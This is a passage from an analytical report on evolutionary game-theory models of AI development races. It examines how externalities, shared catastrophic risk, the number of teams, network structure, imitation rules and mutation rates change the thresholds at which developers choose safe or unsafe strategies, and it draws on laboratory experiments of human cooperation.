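Han and colleagues note that a setback might affect other participants or "society as a whole", but their extension of the model covers only the other participants. Their measure of social welfare is the developers' average payoff. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, likewise equate what society prefers with the sum of the AI companies' payoffs. They add that large externalities (effects on people outside the market) would justify paying the private regulators in their model more generously.

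Including outsiders takes one more parameter. Let each Unsafe team's setback cost them $h$ times the prize. In the same unit as before, two Safe teams together earn 2 per round and two Unsafe teams earn $3(1-p_r)$. The expected damage from two Unsafe teams is $6hp_r$ per round, because their race is shorter and the damage falls within fewer rounds. Safe is better for society when $2 > 3(1-p_r) - 6hp_r$. For any speed advantage, the condition is

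$$p_r > \frac{s-1}{s(1+2h)}.$$

If a setback does no damage to outsiders, the threshold is 0.33. It falls to 0.11 if the damage equals the prize, and to less than 0.02 if the damage is ten times the prize.

This undermines Han and colleagues' warning against regulating short races when the risk is low. In the example, the warning applies whenever the probability of a setback is below a third, but if setbacks seriously harm outsiders, it applies at almost no probability.

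Outsiders can also benefit from AI, which raises the threshold again. If a successful system benefits them by nine times the prize and a setback harms them by ten times the prize, Safe is better for society above 0.11 instead of 0.02. The case for speed therefore depends on how the harm to outsiders compares with the benefit, and the standard model includes neither.

The imitation threshold stays at 0.78 however large the damage to outsiders is, because developers copy whoever earns more and that damage doesn't reduce their earnings. If the law made them pay for all of it, the threshold would fall to 0.33 when the damage equals the prize and to 0.05 when it is ten times the prize. But liability is weakest for the largest damage, because a developer can pay only what it owns.

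Some later papers use a broader measure of welfare. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, define welfare as the population's total payoff minus what an institution spends on rewards and punishments. In one of their examples, 50 players face a prisoner's dilemma, and every unit the institution spends on punishment reduces a defector's payoff by three units. Welfare peaks when about 80% of players cooperate. Harsher punishment increases cooperation further but lowers welfare, because both the institution's spending and the defectors' losses reduce it.

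*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) makes a related criticism that models of outside intervention largely overlook welfare. Subtracting an institution's costs partly addresses this criticism, but a measure based on the players' payoffs still excludes people outside the game.

### When one failure ruins everyone

When Han and colleagues extended setbacks to a Safe rival, making it lose a fraction $\gamma$ of its earnings, they found almost no effect in short races. A Safe team facing an Unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has only a little revenue left to lose in a setback. Because this result follows from the winner-takes-all rule, it is not evidence that shared risk is harmless.

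In long races, a Safe team has earnings to lose. Without detection, imitation favours Conditionally Safe when the risk exceeds $0.5/(2-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the share of its earnings a Safe team loses if its rival fails. This threshold rises from 0.25 when risk is personal ($\gamma = 0$) to 0.33 when a Safe team loses half its earnings and 0.50 when it loses everything. The threshold for Always Safe rises from 0.64 to 0.74. Sharing the risk discourages caution because a team that takes precautions can still lose earnings when its rival fails.

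The extension doesn't change what happens between two Unsafe teams, each of which still loses its earnings only through its own setback. If either team's setback ruins both, two Unsafe teams keep their winnings with probability $(1-p_r)^2$. Safe is then better for the group when

$$1 > 1.5(1-p_r)^2,$$

which requires $p_r$ above 0.18. It is risk dominant when

$$1 > 3(1-p_r) + 1.5(1-p_r)^2,$$

which requires $p_r$ above 0.71. Both thresholds fall, but the dilemma zone becomes wider, because shared ruin damages the group more than it discourages any one team.

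Sharing the prize also does less to remove the dilemma when one team's setback ruins both teams. If the slower team receives 40% of the prize, the dilemma disappears when each team bears its own risk, but with shared ruin it still occurs for setback probabilities between 0.18 and 0.36.

A catastrophe could also cost teams more than the winnings from one race. Suppose a setback ruins both teams and costs each a further sum equal to the whole prize. Safe is then better for the group when the risk is above 0.06, and imitation favours it above 0.33, so the prospect of a larger disaster does restrain developers in this case.

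That restraint depends on the damage being confined to the two teams in a race. If the further loss falls equally on all 100 developers, it lowers everyone's payoff by the same amount. Imitation responds only to differences in payoff, so the threshold returns to 0.71 however large the loss is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for players who reason strategically. In its model, a catastrophe causes every player the same loss, which cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy. A catastrophe can deter a developer only if the developer expects to suffer less of it by being careful.

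Imitation is also a poor description of learning about a catastrophe that happens once. If the first disaster ended the industry, nobody would be left to learn from it. Models in which players look ahead avoid this problem, but the players may still race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximising firms can choose at any time how fast to develop AI, and racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as development can.

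### A dilemma without a race

LaCroix and Mohseni leave out the prize and the speed advantage. In their model, individuals in groups of $N$ decide whether to follow an ethical norm. Each starts with an endowment, set here to 1, and those who follow the norm give up a fraction $c$ of it. If enough members comply, the group avoids a loss. Otherwise, with probability $r$, every member, including those who complied, loses a fraction $m$ of the endowment.

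Only the product $rm$ matters, so a certain loss of 1% has the same effect as a 1% chance of losing everything. This is a strong assumption for a model of catastrophic risk, since it might be impossible to recover from losing everything.

One person's compliance changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one short. Following the norm therefore pays when

$$rm \times \Pr(\text{the group is one short}) > c.$$

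When $rm = 0.5$, $c = 0.1$ and half of each group must comply, group size determines whether compliance can spread. In groups of four, the chance that one member's choice decides whether the group succeeds can be as high as 44%. Compliance then spreads when between 8% and 69% of the population comply, and it settles at 69%, where about 91% of groups succeed. In groups of twenty, the chance of being decisive never exceeds about 18%, so complying brings a member at most 0.09, less than its cost of 0.1. Copying therefore drives the population towards universal non-compliance, where each member expects to keep 0.5 instead of the 0.9 they would keep if all complied.

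LaCroix and Mohseni find the same pattern in their simulations, and they recommend building norms in small, decentralised groups. They also favour voluntary participation, because it lets people who are willing to comply find one another, and they warn against bundling many demands into one agreement. UNESCO's global recommendation on AI ethics fits this advice badly, but they suggest it could set general principles and leave member states to fill in the details.

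In both models, smaller losses from taking precautions and greater risk to the people making the decision favour caution. The models differ in how much harm excessive caution does. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the risks may do less harm than understating them, because failing to cooperate when it matters does more harm than cooperating unnecessarily. In their model, the loss from unnecessary caution is only $c$. In a short race of the standard model, the group loses all the benefits of finishing earlier, which can be much larger.

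Their threshold also means that a few people who ignore the norm do no harm once enough others follow it. This assumption is reasonable for a reporting standard, which can work without universal adoption, but less so for a danger that a single careless developer could cause.

### The cost of precautions

LaCroix and Mohseni's first recommendation is to lower the cost of cooperating. In a short race in the standard model, careful teams mainly give up speed, so a subsidy for safety work would change little unless it also helped them keep pace.

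In a long race, the cost itself matters. Without detection, the range in which developers in the standard model are too careful runs from $c/b$ to $2c/b$. If precautions cost a tenth of revenue instead of half ($c = 0.2$ instead of 1), this range shrinks from 0.25–0.50 to 0.05–0.10.

The range in which developers are too reckless does not shrink in the same way. In a population with only the two unconditional strategies, it runs from 0.50 to 0.64 when $c = 1$ and from 0.10 to 0.27 when $c = 0.2$. Even if precautions were free, imitation would favour Always Safe only above 0.18, because slower teams would still lose part of the market to faster ones. Cheap precautions therefore remove most of the case for encouraging risk-taking in long races but leave a case for restraining it.

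### The defence of a simple baseline

Han and colleagues present their model as a baseline for others to extend, and they list several things it leaves out. For instance, detected misconduct might lengthen a race, and a very general AI system might require the results of several separate races. A model with all these features would have many more parameters that nobody can yet estimate, and it would be hard to tell which of them produced a given result. The effect of each assumption is easier to see in a simple model, and the calculations above are possible only because a short race comes down to four payoffs.

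This is a good defence of using the model to find the direction of an assumption's effect. Sharing the prize favours Safe under every accounting rule tried here, and a higher setback probability favours Safe in every variant. The defence is weaker when policy advice depends on the boundaries between zones, because those boundaries move a long way under assumptions as reasonable as the original ones. Han and colleagues give such advice when they recommend regulation in one zone and warn against it in another. LaCroix and Mohseni are more cautious and treat their own model's results as tentative hypotheses to be combined with evidence and experiments.

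Simplicity is also a poor reason to leave harm to the public out of the model. Including this harm adds one parameter and doesn't change the developers' behaviour, but it can shrink the range of setback probabilities over which regulation does harm from a third of all possible values to less than a fiftieth.

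## Does it matter how many teams race and who imitates whom?

The calculations so far assume that each race has two teams, drawn from a large industry in which any developer can meet and copy any other. Both assumptions affect how often developers play Safe. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own, with $s = 1.5$ and the same simplifications for short races as before.

### Five teams and one prize

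Han and colleagues extended their model to $N$ teams that compete for one prize. If all $N$ teams play Safe, they split the prize and each earns $B/(NW)$ per round, which serves as the unit of payoff here. If even one team plays Unsafe, every Safe team gets nothing. When $j$ teams play Unsafe, they finish early and divide the prize, so each has an expected payoff of $sN(1-p_r)/j$ units per round.

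If all $N$ teams play Unsafe, each team's expected payoff is $s(1-p_r)$, the same as in a two-team race. Safe is therefore better for the group when $p_r$ is above $1 - 1/s$, or 0.33, however many teams compete.

The threshold for imitation does move. With more than two teams, risk dominance compares what each strategy earns in total across all the possible mixes of the group. A Safe team earns 1 if everyone else is Safe and 0 in every other mix. An Unsafe team may be the only one, one of two, and so on up to one of $N$, so its total is

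$$sN(1-p_r)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right) = sNH_N(1-p_r),$$

where $H_N$ stands for the sum in brackets. Imitation favours Safe when this total is less than 1, which means

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{NH_Ns}.$$

The formula gives the familiar threshold of 0.78 for two teams, where $H_N$ is 1.5, and 0.94 for five teams, where $H_N$ is about 2.28.

| Teams in the race | Safe is better for the group above | A lone Unsafe team gains nothing above | Imitation favours Safe above |
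|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Han and colleagues attribute the change to the chance that a group contains at least one Unsafe team, since one is enough to take the prize. If 80% of developers play Safe, a Safe team with one rival gets its share of the prize 80% of the time, but one with four rivals gets it only 41% of the time, because all four must be Safe. Being the only Unsafe team also becomes more tempting, because that team keeps the whole prize, which five teams would otherwise split.

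At $p_r = 0.7$ the two-team race is a stag hunt, but the five-team race is a prisoner's dilemma, so trusting the others to play Safe is no longer enough reason for a team to play it too. Even where the five-team race is still a stag hunt, Safe must be much more common before it spreads. At $p_r = 0.9$ in a large population, the share of developers who must already play Safe rises from 18% in two-team races to 87% in five-team races.

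These thresholds assume that each race draws its teams from a much larger population. If the whole industry consists of five firms in a single race, imitation favours Unsafe at every setback probability below 1. As long as at least one firm plays Unsafe, the Safe firms win nothing and the Unsafe firms have a positive expected payoff, so firms that imitate their more successful rivals move towards Unsafe even when every firm is doing badly.

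### When extra rivals do no harm

The effect of extra teams depends on two payoff rules that already mattered with two teams. If the teams divide the prize in proportion to their speeds, Safe becomes risk dominant above $1 - 1/s$ for any number of teams, so the dilemma zone disappears in larger races as it does with two teams.

The other rule is that nobody else gets the prize when an Unsafe team has a setback. Suppose instead that the Unsafe teams that avoid a setback share the prize, or the Safe teams share it if every Unsafe team has one, and that setbacks are independent. With five teams, the group's threshold rises to 0.80, because at least one of five Unsafe teams will probably avoid a setback and collect the prize early. The threshold for imitation falls to the same value, because a Safe team now has some chance of winning, so the dilemma zone again disappears.

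So more competitors make a race more reckless when the winner takes all and the prize is lost if the leader fails, but not in every race with many teams.

Han and colleagues find that in long races, extra teams widen the range in which developers are too careful. Their calculations for larger groups use revenue of 6 per round, so five teams that each paid 1 for precautions would spend 5 of it. Without detection, Safe is better for the group only when the disaster risk is above $Nc/b$, which is 0.33 for two teams and 0.83 for five. But Conditionally Safe, which in this version stops taking precautions as soon as anyone else does, is risk dominant above $c/b$, or 0.17, in both cases.

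The gap widens because the market's size is held fixed while each added team pays the full cost of precautions. This result also depends on the assumption, questioned earlier, that a Conditionally Safe team can copy a rival's corner-cutting without running the same risk. If the team does run that risk, its threshold equals the group's for any number of teams, so no team is too careful.

### Putting the race on a network

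Cimpeanu and colleagues (2022) added rivals in a different way, by placing developers on a network so that each has its own set of competitors. Each developer runs a separate two-team race against every neighbour, uses the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. It then compares its total with that of a random neighbour and uses the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy that neighbour's strategy. The only strategies available are Always Safe and Always Unsafe.

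They compared three kinds of population:

- In a well-mixed population of 100, everyone is a neighbour of everyone else.
- On a square lattice of 1,024, each developer has four neighbours, like a square on a chessboard whose opposite edges join up.
- On scale-free networks of 1,000, developers have four neighbours on average, but most have only a few while a handful, called hubs, have very many.

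They built scale-free networks in two ways. In one, each newcomer links to two existing developers, preferring those with many links. In the other, each newcomer links to the developers at both ends of an existing link, which creates many triangles of linked developers. The prize, revenue and cost were the same as in the standard model, and races lasted 100 or a million rounds. Each result for a scale-free network averages 25 runs on each of ten networks.

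The lattice changed almost nothing, apart from slightly more Safe behaviour near the top of the dilemma zone in short races. Lattices with eight neighbours gave similar results. On scale-free networks, Unsafe behaviour in short races became less common over nearly the whole range of parameters, and networks with many triangles showed the largest reductions. Cimpeanu and colleagues plot these reductions but give no summary percentage. The reductions were largest when the risk was fairly high, at $p_r$ of 0.65 or more, and absent near the bottom of the dilemma zone, so they still recommend regulation for short races.

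In long races the networks had the opposite effect, making unsafe behaviour more common. This mostly happened where unsafe behaviour raised developers' payoffs, which reduced the need to encourage risk-taking, but occasionally it happened where safe behaviour would have been better.

### Why hubs matter

A hub's advantage comes from adding up payoffs. If two Safe teams in a short race each earn 1 unit, then with $p_r = 0.5$ an Unsafe team expects to earn 1.5 units against a Safe rival and 0.75 against an Unsafe one.

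An Unsafe hub with 20 Safe neighbours earns 30, more than any of them, so they copy it. Once they are all Unsafe too, the hub earns only 15. A Safe hub whose neighbours have copied it earns 20, so if the two hubs are neighbours, the Unsafe one will tend to copy the Safe one. Hubs can therefore lead developers towards the outcome that is better for them as a whole, because the hubs' payoffs now reflect the difference between an all-Safe group and an all-Unsafe group.

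*From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) describes the same change at the level of the population. In its model, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem, where each strategy does better the more common it is, if some members of the network have more links than others. If all members have the same number of links, the result is a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

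If developers compare their average payoff per race instead of their total, the Safe hub with 20 Safe neighbours now scores 1, while an Unsafe developer with four Safe neighbours scores 1.5, so the hub has a reason to copy the Unsafe developer. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided payoffs by the number of neighbours, scale-free networks behaved much like well-mixed populations, though they produced more undesirable Unsafe behaviour in part of the long-race range.

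Payoffs should be summed across races if companies compare themselves with rivals by total profit, and averaged if they compare return on each product. Summing also leaves out the cost of entering more races, which can affect the result. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* finds that unequal networks favour cooperation when participation costs are low, but that costs for each interaction remove the benefit.

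### Developers committed to safety

Cimpeanu and colleagues also fixed some developers as permanently Safe, starting with the best connected (the hubs). In a short race at $p_r = 0.5$, converting the hubs sharply raised safety among the rest. Converting developers with a middling number of links added less, and the effect soon levelled off. When they reversed the order and converted the largest hubs last, there was no steep initial rise. At $p_r = 0.1$, where Unsafe is better for developers, converting hubs raised safety more gradually, and most other developers kept cutting corners.

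The effect was larger in long races, where a single committed developer in the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone Safe. This was true even at $p_r = 0.1$, where the developers would have earned more if they had all played Unsafe. But monitoring already favoured Safe in these simulations. They set the detection probability at 0.6, and at that level a Safe team in a long race earns more than an Unsafe one whichever strategy its rival uses.

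In a well-mixed population, making 10% of developers permanently Safe had very little effect on the others. It also has little effect in a single short race with one prize, because a permanently Safe firm can't protect the careful teams' winnings if any other firm plays Unsafe. The recommendation to concentrate on a few influential developers therefore depends on a network with hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues also suggest making networks more unequal. However, cooperation did best at a moderate level of inequality in the model in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* (Pinheiro and Hartmann, 2017), which is a reason for caution.

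### An old result that depends on who copies whom

The idea that networks can protect cooperation is much older than the AI models. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperators on a lattice can survive by forming clusters. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco found that scale-free networks strongly favour cooperation. Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found in 2006 that, in networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, cooperation can spread if the benefit it gives a neighbour, divided by the cost of helping them, exceeds the number of neighbours.

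All these results depend on the rule developers use to copy each other. Suppose developers form a ring, each running a short race against its two neighbours, and a block of Safe developers sits next to a block of Unsafe ones. At the border, the Safe developer earns $1$ from its Safe neighbour and $0$ from its Unsafe one, while the Unsafe developer earns $3(1-p_r)$ from its Safe neighbour and $1.5(1-p_r)$ from its Unsafe one. Under the Fermi rule, only a comparison between these two developers can move the border, and it favours Safe when $1 > 4.5(1-p_r)$. The threshold for $p_r$ is therefore 0.78, the same as in a large well-mixed population.

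Now let a developer that reconsiders its strategy ignore its own payoff and choose which of its two neighbours to copy, with a slight preference for the one that earns more. The Unsafe developer at the border chooses between a Safe neighbour earning 1 and an Unsafe one earning $3(1-p_r)$. The Safe developer chooses between a Safe neighbour earning 2 and an Unsafe one earning $4.5(1-p_r)$. Safe gains ground on balance when

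$$1 - 3(1-p_r) > 4.5(1-p_r) - 2,$$

which requires $p_r$ above 0.60. The payoffs and the network are the same, but a small change in how developers choose a model to copy has moved the threshold from 0.78 to 0.60. Ohtsuki's rule assumes copying of this kind.

Carlos Roca, José Cuesta and Angel Sánchez reviewed this sensitivity in 2009. The link between hubs and cooperation is also less general than the early results suggested. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks* (2014), Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues found a setting where random networks supported more cooperation than scale-free ones. They concluded that unequal numbers of links may be neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation.

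### What people do on networks

Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave like the imitators in these models. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest test of whether hubs promote cooperation. The researchers placed 625 people on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network whose members had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In every round, each person chose to cooperate or defect, and the same choice applied to all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 against a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing.

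Cooperation followed nearly the same path on both networks. It began at around 60%, fell quickly to about 40%, and then declined slowly to about 30% over 51 rounds. People with many neighbours did not cooperate noticeably more or less than others, although there were too few of them to measure their behaviour precisely.

The players also didn't imitate their more successful neighbours. They could see their neighbours' payoffs, but differences in payoff did not predict what they did next. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, also from 2012, models this kind of behaviour instead of imitation. In that model, the level of cooperation is the same on very different networks and in a well-mixed population.

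The screens in this experiment showed earnings per neighbour, not the large totals that give hubs their influence in the simulations. This weakens the experiment as evidence against adding up payoffs. But people ignored the payoffs they did see, so there is little reason to expect that showing totals would have changed the result.

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argue that most earlier experiments failed because their payoffs did not satisfy Ohtsuki's rule. They arranged people on rings and varied both the payoffs and the number of neighbours. In their first experiment, 109 students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each, and the benefit of cooperation was six times its cost. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours remained the same, but declined when the experimenters reshuffled them every round.

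The second experiment had 1,163 online participants and lasted 15 rounds. It combined benefit-to-cost ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with 2, 4 and 6 neighbours. In the second half of the game, cooperation was stable where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours and kept falling elsewhere. Cooperation declined in reshuffled groups even when the ratio was high enough. In the stable groups, cooperators clustered, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

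The two studies conflict less directly than their titles suggest. Rand and colleagues acknowledge that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' payoffs satisfied a general form of the rule, but point out that the experiment ran only once on each network. Their own evidence comes from rings on which everyone has the same number of neighbours, so it supports an effect of stable neighbours but not of hubs.

The general form of the rule also indicates how far their finding could apply to an AI race. For a game with any four payoffs, it requires

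$$\frac{\pi_{SS} + \pi_{US} - \pi_{UU} - \pi_{SU}}{\pi_{UU} + \pi_{US} - \pi_{SS} - \pi_{SU}} > k,$$

where $k$ is the number of neighbours. In a short race at $p_r = 0.5$, the left side is only 1.4, so even a ring with two neighbours fails the test. With four neighbours, the risk must exceed 0.70. A stable network of this kind would therefore help only near the top of the dilemma zone, between 0.70 and 0.78.

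People cooperate more reliably when they can choose their partners. In an experiment by Rand et al. (2011), cooperation declined on fixed networks but stayed high when participants could often change their links, because they dropped defectors and sought out cooperators. A company can similarly stop sharing research with a careless rival, but the two would still be competing.

### What is a link between AI developers?

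In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, a link between two developers means both that they compete for a prize and that they observe and copy each other. In practice, one relationship can exist without the other. A company may copy the safety practices of a firm in another market, or compete with a firm whose practices it never sees.

Each link in the network is also a separate race with its own prize. A firm with 20 Safe rivals collects half of 20 prizes if it races each one separately, but only 1/21 of one prize if they all compete in the same race. This is why extra rivals favour Safe in the network model and Unsafe in the $N$-team model. A company that sells AI for medicine, driving and translation might resemble a hub in the network, while several companies trying to build the same general-purpose system first are closer to a single race with many teams.

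Cimpeanu and colleagues cite research on alliances between firms and on scientific co-authorship as evidence that real networks are unequal. Those are networks of collaboration, and collaborators don't necessarily compete with or imitate each other. Cimpeanu and colleagues concede that the network connecting real AI developers is uncertain and say that regulators should investigate it before acting. Regulators would need to find out separately who competes for the same prize and whose safety practices others copy.

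The number of developers matters here too. A scale-free pattern is meaningful among 1,000 developers, but hardly among five or ten. If the leading firms all compete with one another, they form a small well-mixed population, with no hubs for a regulator to target.

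## Does it matter how actors learn and how often they err?

Even when everyone can meet and copy everyone else, the predicted behaviour depends on more than payoffs. It also depends on how closely developers follow those payoffs, how often they try something at random, and whether they imitate at all. Calculations below without a named source are this reference's own, and those for short races again leave out revenue and the cost of precautions.

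### One race, two predictions

Take a short race with $s = 1.5$, $p_r = 0.9$ and a prize worth 100 per round ($B/W = 100$, as in Han and colleagues' short races). If developers can only be Always Safe or Always Unsafe, their average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 15 | 7.5 |

The game is a stag hunt in the compliance zone. When a share $x$ of developers is Safe, Safe developers earn $50x$ each and Unsafe developers earn $7.5 + 7.5x$, so Safe developers earn more only if $x$ is above 17.6%. Under the replicator equation, an industry that starts with 15% Safe developers becomes entirely Unsafe, and one that starts with 20% becomes entirely Safe.

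The finite-population model, with 100 developers and $\beta = 0.1$, predicts that everyone is Safe practically all the time, wherever the industry starts.

The two predictions are compatible because they concern different stretches of time. In an Unsafe population of 100, a lone Safe developer has a chance of about 7 in 100,000 of converting everyone, compared with 1 in 100 if neither strategy had an advantage. (The chance of 1 in 6,600 given earlier for the same risk included revenue.) For a lone Unsafe developer among Safe ones, the chance is about 1 in $10^{62}$. The population hardly ever leaves the Unsafe state, but it leaves the Safe state so much more rarely that it spends nearly all of its time there in the long run.

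If one developer a year tried Safe at random, an Unsafe industry would wait about 14,000 years on average for the switch. The long-run average may therefore describe a time long after the race has ended. For any shorter period, the starting point is a much better guide:

| Safe developers at the start, out of 100 | Chance that everyone becomes Safe before everyone becomes Unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% |
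| 10 | 4% |
| 18 | 45% |
| 25 | 91% |
| 30 | 99% |

A temporary programme that moved 30 developers to Safe would almost certainly convert the rest, and the regulator could then stop. Han and colleagues allow for something similar, saying that encouraging developers to adopt the favoured behaviour faster could be useful in the compliance zone.

The starting point matters only when $p_r$ is above 0.67, where the race is a stag hunt. Below that, the two methods agree.

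### How closely copying follows payoffs

The selection strength $\beta$ hardly affects which strategy wins this race in the long run, but it greatly affects how long an Unsafe industry stays Unsafe.

| $\beta$ | Chance that one Safe developer converts 99 Unsafe ones | Long-run share of time all Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 78 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 69 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 14,200 | almost 100% |
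| 1 | 1 in $2 \times 10^{31}$ | almost 100% |

Only the product of $\beta$ and the payoffs matters, so making the prize ten times as large moves the industry down one row. A bigger prize therefore makes a bad starting point harder to escape, but it doesn't move either threshold between the zones.

When selection is very weak, a lone Safe developer's strategy is more likely to take over the population than it would be by chance. This agrees with the one-third rule, which applies to large populations under weak selection. Under that rule, a new strategy beats chance if it becomes advantageous before a third of the population uses it, and Safe becomes advantageous at 18%. The rule fails at $\beta = 0.1$, because developers then rarely copy a rival who earns much less. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, 2010) finds that many updating rules agree when selection is weak, but also identifies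 models that violate the one-third rule.

Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, call selection weak when $\beta$ times the population size is far below 1. In the standard race model that product is 10, and payoffs in short races reach tens of units, so theorems about weak selection don't cover the model.

Some results hold at any selection strength. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, set out when the ranking of strategies by their long-run share can change with $\beta$, assuming rare mutation:

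- With two strategies and races between two teams, the ranking never changes, whatever imitation rule developers use. The boundary at 0.78 is therefore safe from this objection.
- With two strategies and three or more teams per race, the ranking never changes under the Fermi rule, but it can change under another S-shaped rule that looks almost the same. The thresholds for larger races depend on the Fermi rule in this sense.
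- With three or more strategies, there is no guarantee. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the ranking changed at least once in over a quarter of cases with three strategies, in more than half with four, and in almost all with eight.

In long races, the ranking of the three strategies in the standard race model changes with $\beta$. For example, in a long race with $p_r = 0.3$, no detection and 100 developers, Always Unsafe is the most common strategy at $\beta = 0.01$, played 40% of the time against 35% for Conditionally Safe. At $\beta = 0.1$, Conditionally Safe leads by 57% to 35%, and at $\beta = 1$ it is played 96% of the time.

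The 2013 paper explains such reversals through risk dominance. Under strong selection, the outcome depends on which strategy wins each pairwise contest, and Conditionally Safe narrowly beats Always Unsafe. Under weak selection, it depends on the sum of the margins across all contests, and Always Unsafe beats Always Safe by a wide margin. The reversal occurs at setback probabilities between 0.25 and about 0.39, more than half of the range in which developers in the standard model are too careful. The finding that imitation produces excessive caution in long races thus depends on fairly strong selection as well as the doubtful assumption about who bears the risk.

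### A dozen firms instead of a hundred

With twelve frontier AI firms that still race in pairs and copy one another with $\beta = 0.1$, the setback probability above which imitation favours Safe rises only from 0.78 to 0.80. But at $p_r = 0.9$, a lone Safe firm now has a 1 in 15 chance of converting the other eleven, close to the 1 in 12 expected under neutral drift. If one firm tries Safe at random each year, the average wait until all twelve adopt it falls from 14,000 years to about 15.

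With so few firms, a few lucky imitations are enough to reach four Safe firms, the point at which Safe earns more. In an industry of 100, that point is 19. Reaching this threshold depends on firms often copying a rival that earns less, and at $\beta = 1$ the chance falls to about 1 in 700,000. The importance of the starting point therefore depends on population size and selection strength together, and nobody has measured selection strength for AI companies.

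### How often developers try something at random

Most evolutionary models of AI governance use the small-mutation limit, in which developers very rarely try a strategy at random. Suppose instead that a developer who reconsiders its strategy switches with probability $\mu$ regardless of payoffs, and otherwise copies by the Fermi rule. In a large population at $p_r = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the all-Unsafe outcome stops being stable once $\mu$ exceeds about 1.8%. At $\mu = 5\%$, an industry that starts all Unsafe is half Safe after each developer has reconsidered about ten times, and it settles at around 95% Safe.

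Random trials don't always help safety. At $p_r = 0.7$ the game is still a stag hunt, but Unsafe is risk dominant, and a $\mu$ of about 1.2% is enough to move an all-Safe industry towards Unsafe. When the population is evenly split, random switches in the two directions cancel out, and imitation favours the risk-dominant strategy. That strategy therefore takes over quickly if developers experiment often, and eventually if they experiment rarely. When experiments are rare and time is short, the outcome depends on which strategy was common at the start.

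This pattern holds for two-strategy games but not always for games with three. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) gives a three-strategy example in which changing only the mutation rate produces six different orderings of the strategies. The direction of the effect also varies between games. In *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, players can recognise one another by tags, and the population size and selection strength are the same as in the standard race model. More mutation mixes the population in this game, which favours defectors. But Arne Traulsen, quoted by Beck in a 2009 press release, describes a game with punishment and no way to opt out, in which defectors win at low mutation rates and cooperators win at high ones.

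*Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) compares two common simplifications in simulations and concludes that results based on rare mutation are less robust than results based on weak selection. Researchers who use the race model have mostly varied the selection strength $\beta$, so they have tested their assumptions about selection more thoroughly than the riskier assumption of rare mutation.

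### Measuring how people copy

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues tried to measure both numbers in people. They divided 400 students into groups of 16, and each student played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each and two defectors earned 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 40 cents and the cooperator earned nothing. The students could see what their neighbours did and earned. In 15 of the groups, the neighbours stayed the same, and students in these groups made 5,760 decisions to keep or change a strategy.

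At the start, 62% of decisions fitted the rule of copying the neighbourhood's highest earner, oneself included. The share that did not fit, 38%, shrank by about 4% per round, which would leave about 15% in the last round.

To measure random switching, the researchers looked at students whose neighbours had all made the same choice as they had, so they had no other choice to copy. Defectors still switched 25% of the time and cooperators 28%, although the figure for cooperators is based on only 45 cases. Most theoretical models assume much lower rates. If AI developers switched at random 25% of the time, the race at $p_r = 0.9$ would end up about 74% Safe from any starting point.

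The students were also more likely to copy a neighbour's strategy the more that neighbour earned. The Fermi rule fitted best with $\beta = 1.20 \pm 0.25$, with payoffs in euros, so a student would copy a neighbour who earned one euro more with a probability of about 77%. This value of $\beta$ doesn't carry over to companies, whose payoffs are on another scale, but we can compare the product of $\beta$ and the payoff difference. That product could reach 1.9 in the experiment and reaches about 3.5 in the race above at $\beta = 0.1$, so Han and colleagues' value is at least of a similar order. Traulsen and colleagues warn that results derived for weak selection may not hold when selection is this strong.

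The estimate of random trials is harder to apply to firms because a company that changes its safety practices has to hire or dismiss people and rewrite its procedures, whereas a student can switch for a few cents. The researchers also mention that a player surrounded by cooperators may defect deliberately, to profit before somebody else does, and their method counts this as a random trial.

The students may not have been copying success at all. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, cite a later reanalysis of the same data, which found that players responded to how many neighbours had cooperated and to their own previous choice.

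### Other ways to learn

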